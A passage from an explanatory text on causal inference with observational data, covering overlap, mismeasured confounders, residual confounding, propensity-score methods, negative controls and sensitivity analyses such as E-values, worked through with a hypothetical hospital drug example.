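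Statistical software will still print an answer. A linear regression of death on drug and severity assumes that the drug changes the death rate by the same number of points in both grades. The drug lowers the rate by 5 points in mild patients, so the regression gives 5 points for everybody, which implies that 45% of severe patients would die without the drug. A logistic regression instead assumes the same odds ratio in both grades, which implies that 58% would die and that the average benefit is 11.7 points. Both models fit the three death rates in the data exactly and differ only in the missing rate, for severe patients without the drug. In the original table that rate was 50%, and the average benefit was 7.5 points.

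Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives a similar example of a prenatal programme that only specialist hospitals have adopted. The programme makes no difference to newborn deaths in those hospitals, so a regression that adjusts for hospital type estimates an effect of zero. A reader could easily take this to apply to all hospitals.

A gap in overlap can be due to a rule or to chance. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives an example of a rule. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so no sample, however large, will include enough treated patients from this group for a comparison. Chance can produce gaps in small groups. If doctors treat 80% of severe patients and a study has only 10 severe patients,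 there is an 11% chance that all 10 got the drug.

The two kinds of gap can look identical in a table. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) presents invented data in which all 15 people with a certain combination of traits took the treatment. Such people may always take it, but if 1% do not, a sample of 15 will still include no untreated people 86% of the time. A sample would need about 300 such people to have a 95% chance of including even one who was untreated. To tell which kind of gap it is, the researcher has to ask how people came to get the treatment.

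Including patients who could not have received one of the treatments can badly distort results. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod. In one variation, the researchers included patients from before fingolimod was available, who could only have received natalizumab. This moved the result further from their main analysis than any other change they made to the method.

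Researchers can look for overlap in the data, unlike unconfoundedness, but many don't report doing so. In *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, 54 did not mention overlap and only 20 reported checking it.

### Why more variables make overlap harder

Adjusting for more variables usually makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing but makes overlap less plausible, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 kinds of patient, so in a study of 1,000 people, many kinds will have no treated patients or no untreated ones.

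A larger sample would fill those gaps, but it would not help when many variables together almost determine who gets treated. Suppose half the patients get a drug, and each of many unrelated yes-or-no signs is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. No single sign predicts treatment well. With 10 signs, a typical treated patient (6 present, 4 absent) had a 69% chance of getting the drug. That chance is 98% with 50 signs and 99.97% with 100, and by that point nearly every patient was almost certain to get the treatment they got.

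D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, turned this into a general limit. They consider *strict overlap*, in which every case's chance of treatment lies between some η and 1 − η. If half the cases get the treatment and the p variables are unrelated within each group and scaled to a variance of 1, the average difference between the two groups' means can be at most

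√(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 variables and 0.027 with 10,000. In the example with the signs, the groups differ by 0.41 standard deviations on every sign, so strict overlap with η = 0.1 must fail by 100 signs. A researcher who assumes strict overlap while adjusting for thousands of unrelated variables is therefore assuming that the groups were nearly alike before adjustment.

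The limit is much looser when the variables are strongly correlated. Extra variables also don't reduce overlap if they don't help predict treatment. If doctors prescribe by severity alone, then among patients of equal severity, blood group and eye colour don't help predict who gets the drug. Variables that strongly predict treatment do reduce overlap. If such a variable is connected to the outcome only through treatment, leaving it out improves overlap without introducing bias, which is one more reason not to adjust for every available variable.

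### Changing the question to fit the data

When the doctors treat every severe patient, the researcher can still answer some questions. The drug benefits mild patients by 5 points, and its effect on the untreated is the same because they are all mild. Zivich and colleagues also suggest comparing policies that the data cover. Giving the drug to everybody instead of only to severe patients would save 25 of the 500 mild patients. This may be the comparison the hospital needs if nobody is proposing to withhold the drug from severe patients.

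Anyone who wants the effect in all patients has to accept a range. Without the drug, anywhere from none to all of the severe patients might have died, so treating everybody instead of nobody could prevent up to 325 deaths or cause up to 175. If specialists are sure that the drug never raises the death rate of severe patients and lowers it by at most 20 percentage points, the average benefit is between 2.5 and 12.5 points. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) similarly uses explicit assumptions to bound the error from leaving out the cases without overlap.

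A near-gap in overlap makes the estimate depend heavily on a few patients. Suppose 10 of the 500 severe patients go without the drug and 5 of them die. The adjustment formula gives the right benefit of 7.5 points, but one more or one fewer death among those 10 would have moved the estimate by 5 points. *Inverse probability weighting*, one way to compute the formula, counts each patient 1/p times, where p is the patient's chance of getting the treatment they got. Untreated severe patients had a 2% chance of going untreated, so each of the 10 counts as 50 people.

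Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, review many ways of taming such weights. *Trimming* drops patients whose chance of treatment is extreme, for example below 10% or above 90%. *Truncation* keeps them but caps their weights. *Overlap weights* count each treated patient by their chance of not getting the treatment, and each untreated patient by their chance of getting it, so patients who could have gone either way count most. Applied to the hospital with 10 untreated severe patients, they give:

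| Method | Patients the estimate describes | Change in death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | all | −7.5 points |
| Trimming | those with a 10–90% chance of the drug, here the mild ones | −5.0 |
| Overlap weights | all, but a mild patient counts eight times as much as a severe one | −5.5 |
| Weights capped at 10 | meant to be all | +5.8 |

Trimming and overlap weights correctly estimate the effect in a narrower population. Capping the weights gives a biased estimate for the original population, because severe cases make up only a sixth of the weighted untreated group instead of half, and the confounding returns. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study, also warns that truncation may reduce variability but increase bias.

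Trimming can also leave very few cases. D'Amour and colleagues prove a bound implying that if the variables predict treatment correctly in 99% of cases, at most 10% of cases can have a chance of treatment between 10% and 90%.

### A severity grade that is right 80% of the time

Return to the original hospital, where the doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. They judge severity at the bedside, and judge it correctly. But suppose the clerk who enters the grade gets it right only 80% of the time, regardless of the treatment and of whether the patient dies. The researcher has only the clerk's grades:

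| Recorded grade | Treated | Of whom died | Untreated | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 160 | 36 (22.5%) | 340 | 42 (12.4%) |
| Severe | 340 | 129 (37.9%) | 160 | 48 (30.0%) |

The 160 treated patients in the first row, for example, are 80 of the 100 treated patients who were truly mild and 80 of the 400 who were severe. Of these, 4 of the mild patients and 32 of the severe patients die. Since half of all patients have each recorded grade, the adjusted death rate is 0.5 × 22.5% + 0.5 × 37.9% = 30.2% with the drug and 0.5 × 12.4% + 0.5 × 30% = 21.2% without it. After adjustment, the drug appears to raise the death rate by 9 points. The crude comparison gave an increase of 15 points, and the true effect is a reduction of 7.5 points.

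Adjusting for the recorded grade removes only part of the confounding. Half of the treated patients with a recorded grade of mild are really severe, compared with 20 of the 340 untreated ones. The estimate depends on the clerk's accuracy as follows:

| Recorded grade is right | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time (pure guesswork) | +15.0 points |
| 80% | +9.0 |
| 90% | +3.0 |
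| 95% | −1.5 |
| 99% | −6.1 |
| 100% | −7.5 |

The drug looks helpful only when the clerk is right more than about 94% of the time. Every row of this table adjusts for severity, so the phrase "we adjusted for severity" in an article would not tell readers how accurate the clerk was.

Adjusting for the poor grade is still better than ignoring severity. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that the adjusted estimate lies between the crude estimate and the true effect under certain conditions. The errors must be unrelated to treatment and outcome among cases with the same true value, and higher recorded values must go with higher true ones. The confounder's effect on treatment must also have the same direction across its whole range, and so must its effect on the outcome. The hospital example meets these conditions,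 as would a study that records age only in bands or uses census figures with random noise added for privacy.

The guarantee fails if the errors depend on the outcome. Suppose the clerk records every grade correctly, but staff later change the grade to severe for every mild patient who died. Then no patient recorded as mild dies, and among patients recorded as severe, 165 of 405 treated and 90 of 140 untreated patients die. Adjusting for the recorded grade gives a benefit of 12.8 percentage points, compared with the true 7.5.

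Measurement error in the treatment or the outcome often weakens the association between them. In Labrecque's example, a programme that lowers newborn deaths by 0.3 per 1,000 seems to lower them by only 0.18 when the records are wrong about whether 20 of 100 hospitals took part. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) notes that in a linear regression, errors in a confounder instead pull the estimate towards the crude one, whether that is higher or lower. If the crude association is strong and the true effect is zero, the treatment will appear to have an effect.

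### Residual confounding

The confounding that remains after adjusting for an imperfect measure is called *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often it leads to false findings. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49, and adjusting for the thermometer reading reduced it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. These ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation came from the actual temperature. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales had a statistically significant association with deaths 92% of the time after adjusting for the ratings.

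A reliability of 0.4 is typical of a single question in a psychological survey, and psychologists usually accept 0.8 for a full questionnaire. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find an association after adjustment, when the rate should be 5%. The correlations in the table are those of the confounder with the supposed cause and with the outcome:

| Sample | Correlations | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
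|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises with the sample size, even though the correlations get weaker, because the leftover association is real and a larger study is more likely to detect it. Very large databases of health records are therefore especially prone to this kind of false finding.

*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) splits the bias in a linear model into a product of three parts: how strongly the true confounder affects the outcome, how noisy the measured stand-in is, and how closely the stand-in is related to the treatment. A researcher can calculate the last part from the data. A small error in measuring a variable that strongly predicts treatment can leave a large bias, so careful measurement matters most for these variables.

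### Two imperfect measurements

A second imperfect measurement can sometimes let a researcher recover the effect exactly. Suppose the hospital also has a blood test that shows the right grade 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the clerk's. Adjusting for both grades in the ordinary way still gives an apparent harm of 4.4 points. But the researcher can instead use one measurement to choose a group of patients and the other to check the group's make-up.

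The clerk graded half of the 160 treated patients whose blood test shows mild disease as severe, the same share as in the whole hospital. Since the clerk's grade depends only on true severity, this group must have the same mix of truly mild and truly severe patients as the hospital. Its death rate, 22.5%, is therefore the rate we would see if everybody took the drug. The clerk also graded half of the 160 untreated patients whose blood test shows severe disease as severe, so this group's death rate, 30%, is the rate we would see if nobody took it. The difference of −7.5 points is the true effect, and we can calculate it without knowing which patients were really severe.

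A group with exactly the right mix rarely exists. In general, the researcher works out how the death rate changes with the share of patients graded severe, then reads off the rate for the hospital's own share. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) describes this as re-expressing the adjustment formula in terms of observed data, and extends the idea to the front-door formula. In one version of the method, one of the two measurements is allowed to influence the treatment, so it wouldn't matter if the doctors looked at the blood test before prescribing.

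The method needs the two sets of errors to be unrelated, an assumption that fails if the clerk has seen the blood test. It also needs the measurements to vary enough with the hidden confounder, a condition called *completeness* that Guo and colleagues say nobody can test. In a simple example from Zhang and Lee, completeness fails because severity has three levels and the measurement has only two. The researcher therefore no longer has to measure the confounder, but still has to know a good deal about it.

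### Different ways of computing the same formula

Pearl's work mostly concerns whether an effect can be computed, and Imbens complains that it gives little guidance on how to estimate the effect from a limited sample. Estimation is easy with one yes-or-no confounder. The researcher uses *stratification*, dividing the patients by severity and averaging the death rates across the groups. With 20 variables, some of them continuous, almost every patient has a unique combination of values, so the researcher has to rely on some assumption to fill in the missing comparisons.

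In *regression*, the researcher fits a model of the outcome, uses it to predict each patient's risk of death with and without the drug, and averages each set of predictions over all patients. This adds the assumption that the model correctly describes the shape of the relationships. For instance, if newborn deaths are most common among the youngest and oldest mothers, a model with a straight line for age will leave some confounding. Reinhammar and Waernbaum point out that bias from a wrong model does not vanish as the sample grows.

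In *matching*, the researcher pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one, assuming that the pairs are similar enough. Matching also tends to change which effect is estimated. If the researcher matches every treated patient in the hospital to an untreated one of the same severity, each of the 100 untreated severe patients has to be used four times, and the estimate is −9 points, the effect among the treated.

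The propensity score, or chance of treatment, is 0.2 for mild patients and 0.8 for severe ones. A researcher can use it to match, stratify or weight patients. With weighting, each treated mild patient counts 5 times and each treated severe patient 1.25 times, so the treated group represents 1,000 people. Of these, 5 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 225 die, which is 22.5% again. The researcher now needs a correct model of how patients came to get the drug, instead of a correct model of the outcome.

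*Doubly robust* methods combine the outcome model with the propensity score and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct. They take the outcome model's prediction and add the average of its errors, weighted using the propensity score. Suppose the outcome model leaves out severity and predicts a death rate of 33% for anybody on the drug. The weighted death rate among the treated is 22.5%, so the average error is −10.5 points and the corrected estimate is 22.5%. If the outcome model is right and the propensity score is wrong, the errors average zero within each grade, so the correction is zero. If both models leave out severity, the estimate stays at 33%.

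Researchers increasingly fit these models by machine learning, which requires fewer assumptions about the shape of relationships between variables but makes good overlap more important. Zivich and colleagues applied a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to their table with the group of 15. With one setting, the results were close to those from a logistic regression. With another, the estimated probability of going untreated was zero for everyone in the group, so calculating the weights required dividing by zero.

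Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, compared nine ways of using propensity scores on the records of 11 million patients with high blood pressure, adjusting for about 12,000 variables at a time. They tested the methods on 160 outcomes that the drugs should not affect, so the correct result was no difference, whichever patients a method's estimate applied to. One-to-one matching and weighting with a simple form of trimming did best overall, and another form of trimming produced the most false findings. An earlier comparison ranked weighting with trimming well below matching. Li and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting.

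The choice of method affects precision and how much errors in the models matter, but every method adjusts for the same variables. In the second hospital, where the drug does nothing and a hidden trait determines who dies, stratification, regression with the right model for the recorded variables, weighting and a doubly robust method all estimate a benefit of 7.5 points. In the doubly robust method, either model can compensate for an error in how the other handles severity, but neither includes the trait.

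## Checking the graph and measuring how fragile the result is

Some calculations on the hospital's records can show that the researchers' graph is wrong, and others show how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result. But no calculation on these records can prove that the researchers have measured every confounder they need.

### Independences that the records can contradict

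Each missing arrow in a causal graph implies that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. If the data show a clear association between them, something in the graph is wrong. The seven-variable hospital graph leaves out four of its 21 possible arrows:

| Omitted arrow | These should be unrelated | Among patients with the same |
|---|---|---|
| age → hospital quality | age and hospital quality | severity |
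| frailty → hospital quality | frailty and hospital quality | severity |
| hospital quality → unsteadiness | hospital quality and unsteadiness | severity |
| frailty → drug | frailty and the drug | age, severity, hospital quality, unsteadiness |

The two hospitals recorded neither frailty nor unsteadiness, so the researchers can test only the first row. Suppose that 200 of the 500 severe patients are 70 or older, and that ambulance crews took 140 of them (70%) and 216 of the 300 younger patients (72%) to the better hospital. Chance typically shifts such a difference by about 4 percentage points, so this 2-point difference is consistent with the graph. Chance would rarely produce figures as far apart as 60% and 80%. If the researchers had found those, the crews might be taking age into account, or older people might live closer to the worse hospital, and in either case the researchers would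 have to change the graph.

Passing this test does not show that the graph is right. The adjustment set depends on there being no arrow from frailty to the drug, and the test cannot detect that arrow. Even if the arrow belongs in the graph, age and hospital quality are still unrelated among equally severe patients.

A new study could allow a more useful test by having doctors record unsteadiness and by obtaining a frailty score that the doctors never see. If frailty is unrelated to the drug in the fourth row, any score that depends only on frailty and chance is also unrelated to the drug. Even a rough score could therefore reveal the missing arrow, although a rougher score requires more patients.

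In large graphs, some tests will fail by chance even if the graph is correct. A graph with 12 variables and half of the 66 possible arrows implies 33 independences, so at the usual 5% threshold, one or two tests will fail on average. The size of an unexpected association is therefore a better guide than its p-value to whether the graph is wrong. Tennant and colleagues found no article that reported testing its graph.

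### Negative controls

Another check uses a *negative control outcome*, which the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. If treated and untreated cases still differ on this outcome after adjustment, the adjustment has missed something.

In one version of the second hospital, the drug is useless and doctors tend to withhold it from frail patients. At each grade of severity, a quarter of the treated and half of the untreated are frail. Suppose that 40% of frail patients and 8% of the others had a fall in the month before admission. The drug cannot have prevented those falls. Yet among patients with the same grade of severity, 16% of the treated and 24% of the untreated had fallen, so the two groups already differed before treatment.

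Studies of influenza vaccines provide a real case. Many had found that older people who got the vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season than those who did not. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and also looked at the months when the virus was not circulating. Here are the risks among the vaccinated, as a ratio to the risks among the unvaccinated:

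| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The influenza vaccine appeared to work best before influenza was circulating. This is probably because people close to death often do not get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 in every period, so it did not help.

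The negative control shows that the estimate of 0.56 is untrustworthy, but not what the right number is. Correcting the second row by dividing it by the first gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raises the death rate by 44% during the season. More probably, the confounding faded over the winter as the frailest unvaccinated people died.

Researchers can also use a *negative control exposure*, which shares confounders with the exposure being studied but can have little or no effect on the outcome. For example, to find out whether smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight, they also look at the father's smoking. Both parents' smoking is related to the family's income and diet, but far less of the father's smoke reaches the fetus. The mother's smoking has a much stronger association with birth weight, which suggests that income and diet are not the main reason for that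 association.

A negative control can detect only the confounders it shares with the real comparison. If the hidden trait in the second hospital were a weak heart that never caused falls, the count of earlier falls would be the same in both groups and the researchers would be wrongly reassured. A difference in falls can also be a false alarm, because something may affect falls and the prescription without affecting survival. Researchers are more likely to notice either mistake if they use many controls. Li and colleagues, for example, compared methods on 160 outcomes that blood pressure drugs should not affect.

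### An answer that doctors reject

Researchers sometimes know enough about a treatment to recognize a wrong estimate. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on deaths in hospital, using three large databases of intensive care records. They adjusted for age, sex, physiological measurements and a standard severity score, but in all three databases ventilation still seemed to raise the death rate among the patients who received it. Specialists would strongly reject this result because doctors generally have a reason for ventilating someone, and the researchers call it a near-certain signature of unmeasured confounding.

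That diagnosis is plausible, but the wrong answer alone isn't enough to confirm it. Poor overlap could also contribute if nearly all of the sickest patients are on ventilators.

Plečko and colleagues think it is too hard for a doctor to list every unmeasured cause of ventilation and death. To help find these causes, they propose showing the doctor two patients who look alike in the records, one treated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. Anything that influenced the decision must have been available to the doctor at the time, so the doctor may be able to name it. In our example, a doctor might look at two severely ill 80-year-olds in the better hospital and remember that the one who didn't get the drug had swayed when she stood up.

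Much depends on which pairs the doctor sees. Plečko and colleagues compare several ways of choosing them:

- The two patients have the same recorded values.
- They have the same propensity score.
- The treated patient looks *healthier* than the untreated one on every recorded measure, for example with a severity score of 5 against 10.
- The researcher picks a treated and an untreated patient at random, as a baseline.

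In the third kind of pair, the recorded severity cannot explain why the healthier-looking patient got the treatment, so the doctor has to give another reason. This works less well when hidden and recorded signs of illness are closely correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a recorded sign and a hidden one agree in 90% of patients. The healthier-looking treated patient then has the hidden sign only 18% of the time, against 87% for the sicker-looking untreated one, so the hidden sign usually can't explain the difference in treatment.

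No doctors took part in the tests. In the first test, the researchers used real patients from one database but simulated their treatment and survival, with ten conditions from the clinical notes as hidden confounders. They assumed an ideal doctor who sees every way the treated patient is sicker and names one at random. This doctor named a hidden confounder most often with pairs of the first and third kinds, less often with pairs matched on propensity scores, and least often with random pairs.

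The second test used the real treatment decisions, with a language model trained to predict ventilation in place of the doctor. The researchers took 2,000 pairs with similar propensity scores and deleted one condition at a time from the treated patient's notes. They recorded a condition as a candidate if deleting it lowered the predicted chance of ventilation by more than one percentage point. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically plausible, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and bleeding in the brain. The other three were edema, pain and nausea.

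Adjusting for the plausible candidates did not significantly change the estimate, and ventilation still seemed to increase mortality. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too incomplete, since they mention even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients. The test therefore produced a sensible list of possible confounders but did not improve the estimate. It is still unclear whether real doctors can explain their decisions in this way, and they can't name a cue they respond to without noticing, like the pallor in the second hospital.

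### Smoking and the hidden gene

When researchers can't find or measure a confounder, they can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. The best-known early calculation of this kind concerned smoking. In a large American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, smokers developed lung cancer at 10.73 times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the smoking and the cancer. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied with this calculation in 1959.

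To follow their argument, suppose that Fisher was right and smoking does nothing. Let the gene multiply the risk of lung cancer by g, and let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the share of non-smokers. The ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is then

RR = (1 + (g − 1)·p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)·p₀)

The top of this fraction is at most g and the bottom is at least 1, so the ratio cannot exceed g. It cannot exceed p₁/p₀ either, because without the two 1s the fraction would be exactly p₁/p₀, and adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 moves it closer to 1. So a gene that explains a ratio of 10.73 must multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73 and be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. In an abstract that Schield reproduces, Cornfield and colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

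Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the 1959 paper with dealing Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow" and proves a similar result for odds ratios. The algebra alone doesn't rule out the gene Fisher proposed. The argument also relies on the judgement that nobody could have overlooked such a powerful cause of cancer, which is easier to accept for a ratio of 10.73 than for a ratio of 1.3.

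### A bound for any hidden confounder

Cornfield's two conditions are necessary, but a confounder can meet both and still be too weak. Suppose that the gene is a times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so that p₀ = p₁/a. The ratio above then rises with p₁ and is largest when every smoker has the gene. Setting p₁ = 1 gives

largest possible ratio = a·g / (a + g − 1)

This quantity is the *bounding factor*. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the same limit holds for any hidden confounder, including several variables at once, variables with many levels, and variables whose effect differs between treated and untreated cases. In the general version, a is the largest ratio between the frequency of any value of the confounder among the treated and its frequency among the untreated. The other strength, g, compares the value of the confounder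 with the highest risk and the one with the lowest, within the treated or the untreated group, whichever gives the larger ratio. Then

true ratio ≥ observed ratio / bounding factor

For smoking, a gene with both strengths equal to 10.73 has a bounding factor of 5.63. It would meet both of Cornfield's conditions, but smoking would still multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91.

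We can try this on the hospital by pretending that nobody recorded severity. The crude death rates of 33% with the drug and 18% without it give a ratio of 1.83, which makes the drug look harmful. Severity is four times as common among the treated (80% against 20%). It multiplies the death rate by 8 in the treated group (40% against 5%) and by 5 in the untreated group. The bound uses the larger of these, so the two strengths are 4 and 8. The bounding factor is 32/11 = 2.91, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.83 / 2.91 = 0.63. The actual value is 22.5% / 30% = 0.75. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst confounder with those two strengths, and severity biases the ratio slightly less than that.

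Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding later condensed the bound into a single number, the *E-value*. It is the strength that a confounder needs on both sides, if the two strengths are equal, to explain away an observed ratio completely. Setting a = g and the bounding factor equal to the observed ratio RR gives a² = RR·(2a − 1), and solving for a gives

E-value = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

The E-value for the crude hospital ratio is 1.83 + √(1.83 × 0.83) = 3.07, and for smoking and lung cancer it is 20.95. If a treatment seems protective, the researcher first inverts the ratio, so the hospital's adjusted ratio of 0.75 becomes 1.33, which has an E-value of exactly 2. A hidden trait that is twice as common among untreated patients and doubles the risk of death could therefore account for the drug's whole benefit, even though it would be a much weaker confounder than severity.

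A confounder can explain away a result even if its association with either the treatment or the outcome is weaker than the E-value, as long as the other association is strong enough. To explain away the ratio of 1.83, a trait that is only twice as common among the treated would have to multiply the death rate by 11. Exceeding the E-value on just one of the two associations may not be enough. An observed ratio of 3 has an E-value of 5.45, but Ding and VanderWeele show that a confounder with strengths of 5.5 and 3.1 can produce a ratio of at most 2.24.

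Researchers can also calculate how strong hidden confounding must be to move an estimate to a value other than 1. If a hidden confounder were equally strongly associated with the treatment and the outcome, both associations would have to be at least 4.3 to turn the true 0.75 into the crude 1.83. The E-value cannot reveal a masked effect, because an estimate close to 1 always has an E-value close to 1, whether the treatment does nothing or a confounder is cancelling its effect.

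The analysis also needs to account for chance. Ding and VanderWeele describe an observed ratio of 2.1 with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.1. A confounder with strengths of 2.5 and 3.5 could reduce the ratio to 1.2, which is still above 1, but the lower end of the interval would fall to 0.8. They recommend reporting how much confounding would bring the estimate to 1, meaning no effect, and how much would bring the interval to include 1.

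The title of their paper is accurate in a limited sense. Calculating how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result requires no assumptions, but ruling out a confounder that strong requires some knowledge of the subject. *The impossible confounder* (2025) tries to quantify that knowledge for COVID-19 vaccines, where one estimated risk ratio was 0.08. With a wide range of possible confounder strengths, the paper finds only a 3.9% probability that confounding could explain such a ratio. That percentage depends on the range the researchers chose, but the E-value is 24.5, so their conclusion depends little on the percentage.

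For influenza vaccines, by contrast, confounding produced the ratio of 0.39 before the season, even though its E-value is 4.6. This negative control shows that older people differ that much in ways nobody recorded. A reader who had only the ratio of 0.56 during the season, with its E-value of 3.0, might well have doubted this.

### Shares of variation instead of ratios

The E-value suits outcomes that people measure as ratios of risks. For linear regression there is an older formula, which describes *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose that Y = τX + γU + noise, where τ is the effect of the treatment and U is hidden, and that U differs on average by δ between cases whose treatment differs by one unit. Leaving U out of the regression gives a slope of

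τ + γδ

The bias is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome (γ) multiplied by its imbalance between treatment levels (δ). But γ and δ are hard to guess for a variable that nobody has measured and whose units may not even have been chosen.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, rewrote the formula so that the units cancel:

size of bias = s · √( R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X) )

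Here R²_X is the share of the variation in treatment that U explains, out of what the measured variables leave unexplained. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that U explains, out of what the treatment and the measured variables leave unexplained. The factor s, calculated from the data, is the standard deviation of the leftover outcome divided by that of the leftover treatment.

Their *robustness value* plays the same part as the E-value. It is the share R that U would have to explain on both sides to reduce the estimate to zero. Setting both shares to R and the bias equal to the estimate gives R² / (1 − R) = f², where f is the size of the estimate divided by s, and so

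R = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the hospital example, a linear regression of death on drug and severity estimates an effect of −7.5 percentage points, and s is almost exactly 1. The robustness value is 7.2%, which means that a hidden variable explaining 7.2% of the remaining variation in both treatment and death would be enough to remove the drug's apparent benefit.

Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest an extreme case, in which the hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. It would then have to explain only 0.55% of the remaining variation in treatment to account for the whole estimate. The second hospital is such a case, because the trait decides who dies. Although the trait has very little to do with the doctors' decisions there, the whole estimate is false.

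Percentages like these mean little on their own, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden variable with a measured one, a practice called *benchmarking*. Severity explains 36% of the variation in treatment, and 12% of the variation in death that treatment leaves unexplained. A hidden variable with a tenth of those shares would shift the estimate by at most 2.1 points. One with half of them could shift it by 11.6 points, more than the whole effect. The hospital's researchers would therefore have to argue that no variable they missed explains even half as much of the variation as severity does.

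Inoue and colleagues applied both measures to 1,461 Americans followed from the early 1970s until 1992. People with very low incomes were more likely to die, with an adjusted ratio of 1.27. The E-value was 1.86, or 1.21 for the lower end of the confidence interval. In a linear regression, the increase was 6 percentage points and the robustness value was 7.6%. In their analysis, even a confounder three times as strong as sex would not explain the result. But sex is a lenient benchmark in a study of deaths among adults of all ages, because age probably predicts death much better. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of insect-borne diseases in Colombia, uses a stricter benchmark, the most influential of its measured confounders.

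Any benchmark relies on the doubtful assumption that the missing variables resemble the measured ones. Knaeble and Hughes instead ask specialists for an upper limit on how much of the variation in treatment and outcome *any* set of causes could explain, given the role of chance, and then calculate the range of effects that this limit allows. Readers can interpret that range directly, whereas with a robustness value they must still decide whether 7% is a lot. In many subjects, though, nobody knows how much of the variation is due to chance, which makes the limit hard to set.

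### The dispute over E-values

E-values became popular quickly. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Sjölander, 2020) cites a search by Manuel Blum and colleagues that found 516 of them in 87 papers by the end of 2018. Critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, objected that researchers were using E-values as a quick way to dismiss confounding.

One complaint is that the E-value is merely the risk ratio on a different scale. A study that adjusted for nothing and a study that measured every important confounder will have the same E-value if both find a risk ratio of 1.83. Defenders reply that readers were always meant to compare the E-value with the confounders that are plausible in the field and ask which of them the study already adjusted for. That is a good answer in principle, but only 19 of the 87 papers in Blum's search related their E-values to the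 strength of likely confounders. The researchers' judgments about confounding evidently did not depend on the E-value, since the median was 1.82 where they thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

Ioannidis and colleagues also point out that many weak confounders can add up to a strong one. Ding and VanderWeele's bound allows for this, because the hidden confounder can be a whole list of variables. But readers then have to judge the strength of the whole list, and they naturally think of one variable at a time. Suppose ten unrelated traits are each 1.3 times as common among the treated, and each multiplies the risk by 1.3. One of them can produce a risk ratio of at most 1.06. All ten together can produce 1.73, which has an E-value of 2.85. Someone who looked for a single confounder with strengths of 2.85 would find none and wrongly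 trust the result.

A more technical criticism is that the bound can be needlessly wide. In Sjölander's example, 90% of people get the treatment, and 99% of the treated die, compared with 90% of the untreated. With both strengths equal to 10, Ding and VanderWeele's formula allows a true ratio as low as 0.21, but the observed deaths alone show that it cannot be below 0.9. Sjölander proves that this problem never affects the E-value, because whenever the bound allows confounding to explain away the whole association, some possible confounder could do so. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers other bounds for yes-or-no outcomes, which need one fewer strength and are sometimes tighter.

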